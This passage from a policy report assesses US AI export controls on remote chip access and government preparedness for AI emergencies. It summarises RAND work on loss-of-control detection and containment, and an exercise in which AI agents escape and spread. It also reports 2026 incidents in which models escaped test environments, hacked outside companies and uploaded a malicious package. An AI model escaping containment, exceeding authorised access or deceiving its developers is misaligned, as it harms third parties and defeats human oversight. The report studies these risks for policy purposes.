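Ten months later the government closed much of the rental gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined performance score of 12 million. An H200 scores 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model.

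Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. That might be enough to answer customers' questions with a finished model, but training a large one requires chips that exchange data constantly. Centres that already provide more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

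The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the government justified by saying that buyers there might divert them. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework as well. The government did more on rented computing than the plan, which did not address it, and more than the submissions that had asked only for customer checks.

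BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS must now interpret a complicated rule it did not draft, which raises some doubt about enforcement.

Some members of Congress want firmer limits. A statute would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which the administration can relax as part of a trade deal. In 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China, but negotiators left it out of the final text. Another 2025 bill, the Chip Security Act, was written to require location verification.

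### Are the controls worth their cost?

Export controls have cost American companies money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when the government restricted the H20. Lost sales also leave less money for research, and American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports an industry warning that heavy controls could hurt American firms more than their rivals.

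Critics also expect the controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking, because they give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The critics have a point, since Chinese developers already use Huawei's Ascend chips to run finished models. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and Huawei still cannot make nearly enough chips.

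The controls have hurt Chinese developers too. In its comment on the Framework, IAPS wrote that the controls had reduced China's access to computing power and raised the price of what it could still get. It is uncertain how much of China's shortage the controls caused, since Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without them. But limits on chipmaking equipment have surely made it harder for Huawei to catch up.

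However, developers can still build good models when chips are scarce. On 20 January 2025, a week after the Commerce Department published the Framework, DeepSeek released its R1 model. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described R1 as an engineering feat that made it far easier for AI to spread around the world. If Chinese engineers keep getting more out of each chip, the controls will delay them less, and the value of any delay depends on how the United States uses the time.

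The effect on other countries is harder to judge. Harithas (2025) warned that countries in the Framework's middle tier might work together on a "Third Way", mid-range AI technology good enough to make them less dependent on the United States. Huawei could not supply many of them while it was short of chips for China itself, but more will be able to turn to it as its output grows. The November rule may add to these countries' resentment, because qualifying American companies can still bring advanced chips into the five newly restricted countries without a licence, while local competitors must apply for one.

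## What did they propose for AI emergencies, and did the plan provide for them?

Emergency planning is for the harm that security rules, model tests and export controls fail to prevent. People need to know beforehand who is responsible for detecting it, whom to tell and who may order a shutdown.

Several organisations asked for such preparation in the consultation, according to the Center for AI Policy's newsletter *AI Policy Weekly 67* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, wanted "comprehensive emergency response protocols". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wanted a senior National Security Council official to coordinate an operations centre that would monitor frontier AI. The Center for AI Policy proposed recognising frontier AI as a critical infrastructure sector to help gather data on cyber incidents. These requests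 and RAND's published work cover six needs: early detection, channels for reporting, an agency in charge, written response plans, regular exercises and the legal power to act.

### Three kinds of emergency

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, the developer can close their accounts and give investigators its logs, unless the criminals are running an open model on their own machines. If a model that helps run a power grid makes a bad decision, there is no attacker to find. Operators switch the model off and return to manual control, provided they still have staff who can run the grid that way.

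Loss of control is harder to deal with because the AI system may interfere with the response. It may have copied itself to other machines, so shutting down one data centre would not be enough, and it may be able to read responders' messages. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, the useful work has to be done beforehand, by limiting what an AI system could attack.

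In the first hours, it may be unclear which kind of emergency is under way. Engineers at a water company, for example, might know only that the pumps have stopped.

### From the first warning to containment

RAND's most detailed work on AI emergencies is a report on loss of control by Somani and colleagues, published on 30 July 2025. The plan had come out a week earlier, so any overlap is not evidence that the report influenced it. Somani and colleagues divided the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation.

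Researchers have seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception and attempts at self-preservation. But there is no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which signs matter most. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than it does in use. Somani and colleagues wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also wanted better benchmarks and more information sharing, including about who has large amounts of computing power.

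The researchers found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Suppose a developer's night shift sees a model copying files to an unknown server. Without a threshold, the staff must decide for themselves whether to wake an executive, who must then decide whether to call the government. The report recommended that developers write and practise escalation protocols for passing warnings to people who can act on them. It also recommended that governments set up disclosure channels, protect whistleblowers, and "consider" mandatory reporting.

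Ordinary tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential for containing an AI system, but they may not be enough, and they may fail altogether if the AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. The RAND researchers called for containment measures that developers can use quickly and adapt, and for more research on how to contain AI systems. This was the least developed part of their advice, because nobody yet knows which methods would work against a highly capable system.

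### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND researchers also staged such an emergency in their "Day After" exercises on AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest.

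The exercise opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

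The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help, so some players in every session wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

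The players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but did not know which those were, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the manufacturers, some of them foreign. They also wanted to capture a copy of the AI and study it, but most of the experts they would need work for private companies. Players in one session pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the communications needed to organise a response. Ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

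The designers decided that the AI would escape and spread, so the exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is. The groups also differed a good deal, and one consisted of eleven analysts and one government staff member. The list of missing capabilities is more useful, because players in all four sessions wanted targeted shutdowns, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China.

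### What the plan contains on emergencies

The plan's section on AI incident response, reproduced by AGORA, is meant to limit damage to critical services and infrastructure if AI systems fail. NIST, including CAISI, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams' standards and equipment account for AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", portable tool sets that a team can take to an incident.

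The plan also calls for the government to revise the playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Federal agencies follow these step-by-step instructions during a cyber incident. The revised playbooks would require an agency's head of information security to consult its chief AI officer, CAISI and others, as appropriate.

Under a separate heading, the plan proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Industries such as banking already have similar centres, where competitors tell one another about attacks. If one water company found tampering in its AI software, the others could check theirs the same day.

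| Request | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings of AI threats | A new centre for critical infrastructure | Adopted |
| Response plans for AI incidents | AI added to cyber playbooks and standards | Partly adopted |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Agencies "encourage" sharing of AI vulnerabilities | Partly adopted |
| Methods for containing a runaway AI | Research on AI control, but no response plan | Partly adopted |
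| Thresholds for declaring an emergency | Nothing | Absent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing | Absent |
| One agency in charge during an AI emergency | Nothing | Absent |
| Regular emergency exercises | Nothing | Absent |
| Legal powers for an AI emergency | Nothing | Absent |
| A channel to China | Nothing | Absent |

The plan covers failures in critical services best, since its incident-response heading is explicitly about them. It covers misuse through cyberattacks fairly well. For biological weapons, it offers preventive measures, such as requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, but no specific plan for responding to an AI-assisted attack. None of its emergency measures mentions loss of control, though some would still help because a runaway AI system would probably spread by exploiting the same software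 flaws as a human hacker.

### Gaps in the plan and in the law

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for CNAS, called the plan a strong foundation and listed what it left out. They noted that CISA's incident playbook applies to confirmed or suspected malicious cyber activity. An AI system that shut down a hospital's computers by mistake might not count, so they wanted the revised playbooks to define an "AI incident". Their definition would include attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that endanger infrastructure or national security. Loss of control would have to count as a failure, although it calls for a very different response from an ordinary malfunction.

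They also wanted AI companies to join the information-sharing centre, because the companies will often be the first to notice an incident. Companies share more when the law keeps what they disclose out of lawsuits and public records. One of the main laws that provided this protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when the authors finished their report.

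Egan and colleagues wanted the government to hold regular exercises like the two on AI that CISA's partnership with industry held in 2024. The June exercise brought together officials from the FBI and the NSA and staff from companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. CISA used the lessons from both exercises in a guide it published in January 2025.

The researchers proposed a full-time board to investigate AI incidents, with the power to demand evidence, and legal protections for companies that cooperate. They drew on the experience of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts. That board investigated how Chinese hackers got into American government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, and blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. But it completed only three major investigations, could not compel companies to give evidence, and lost all its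 members in early 2025, when the administration dismissed them.

Legal authority would be the hardest gap to fill in the middle of a crisis. CISA can issue emergency directives, and in 2024 it gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a critical flaw, but private companies do not have to obey these directives. The president can gain more than 130 statutory powers by declaring a national emergency. The most used of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies only to threats that come at least in substantial part from abroad, and a model that escaped from a laboratory in California would not obviously qualify. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad power over domestic industry, but its key provisions had expired by November 2025. Congress passed all these laws long before frontier models existed, so lawyers would have to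 work out quickly how they applied.

### The test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a smaller version of the problem. Its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and carried out a hack. In a CNAS commentary, Scanlon and Egan called it the first publicly known incident of its kind.

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. The company reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it. Anthropic concluded that the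 models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

These incidents fall between the usual categories. Nobody had misused the models and no critical service had failed, but the models had acted outside the limits their developer intended. The intrusion would have looked like any other hack to a company whose systems they entered. This is a small-scale version of the attribution problem in RAND's exercise, with a testing mistake added to the possible explanations.

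Anthropic investigated its own models and published its findings. It is less clear who first noticed each intrusion, or whether federal officials heard before the public did. The disclosures took six weeks, which is tolerable for a contained incident but would be far too slow for an AI system that is still spreading.

The plan gave Anthropic no duty to report any of this. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. But its definition counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls. Intrusions that hurt nobody and involved no concealment would probably not have to be reported. Other developers could learn from such near misses, so requiring reports only after someone is injured is too late.

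Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. With a shared reporting system, a warning from the first developer might have led the others to check their test environments sooner.

### A channel to China

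The players in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already know each other and understand the threat. In its response to the consultation, CNAS had asked for regular talks with China on AI security. Egan and colleagues later proposed that officials, academics and companies hold a dialogue on incident response. They cited the convention on assistance after nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

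The plan discusses China mainly as a rival. The US government went further than the plan in September 2026, when it announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 covers AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services that September. American officials will therefore probably find Chinese counterparts who have thought about the problem. Cooperation would be harder in the first days of an attack, when each government might suspect the other and neither would want to reveal which of its systems had failed.

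### Is this planning for science fiction?

Sceptics can object that nobody has seen an AI system take over factories, and that a government planning for imaginary disasters will waste money and may give itself dangerous powers. Even Egan and colleagues warned against policies based only on speculative fears.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argued that leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's strategy. Policymakers could see many of the underlying forces beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging outcomes. Chorev and Predd argued that because nobody can know how AI will develop, leaders should prepare for several possibilities. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) makes a similar case, using the examples of counter-terrorism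 and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing.

The historical examples are somewhat selective, since all three crises happened. Many feared crises never do, and planners cannot prepare fully for every one. The argument therefore supports cheap, general preparations more strongly than expensive ones designed for a single scenario.

The incidents of 2026 weakened the objection by showing that models can break into real systems without anyone intending it, but they did not show that a model could resist a determined effort to shut it down. In July, RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) warned that damaging AI incidents might become persistent as autonomous agents spread through the economy. If so, the government needs a routine for handling them even if the worst case never happens.

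Many of the measures would be useful even without an AI emergency. Backup systems for water and power also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, and exercises cost little. Shutdown switches in robots and vehicles are harder to justify. Players in two of RAND's sessions raised concerns about security and civil rights, and a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would be an obvious target for hackers.
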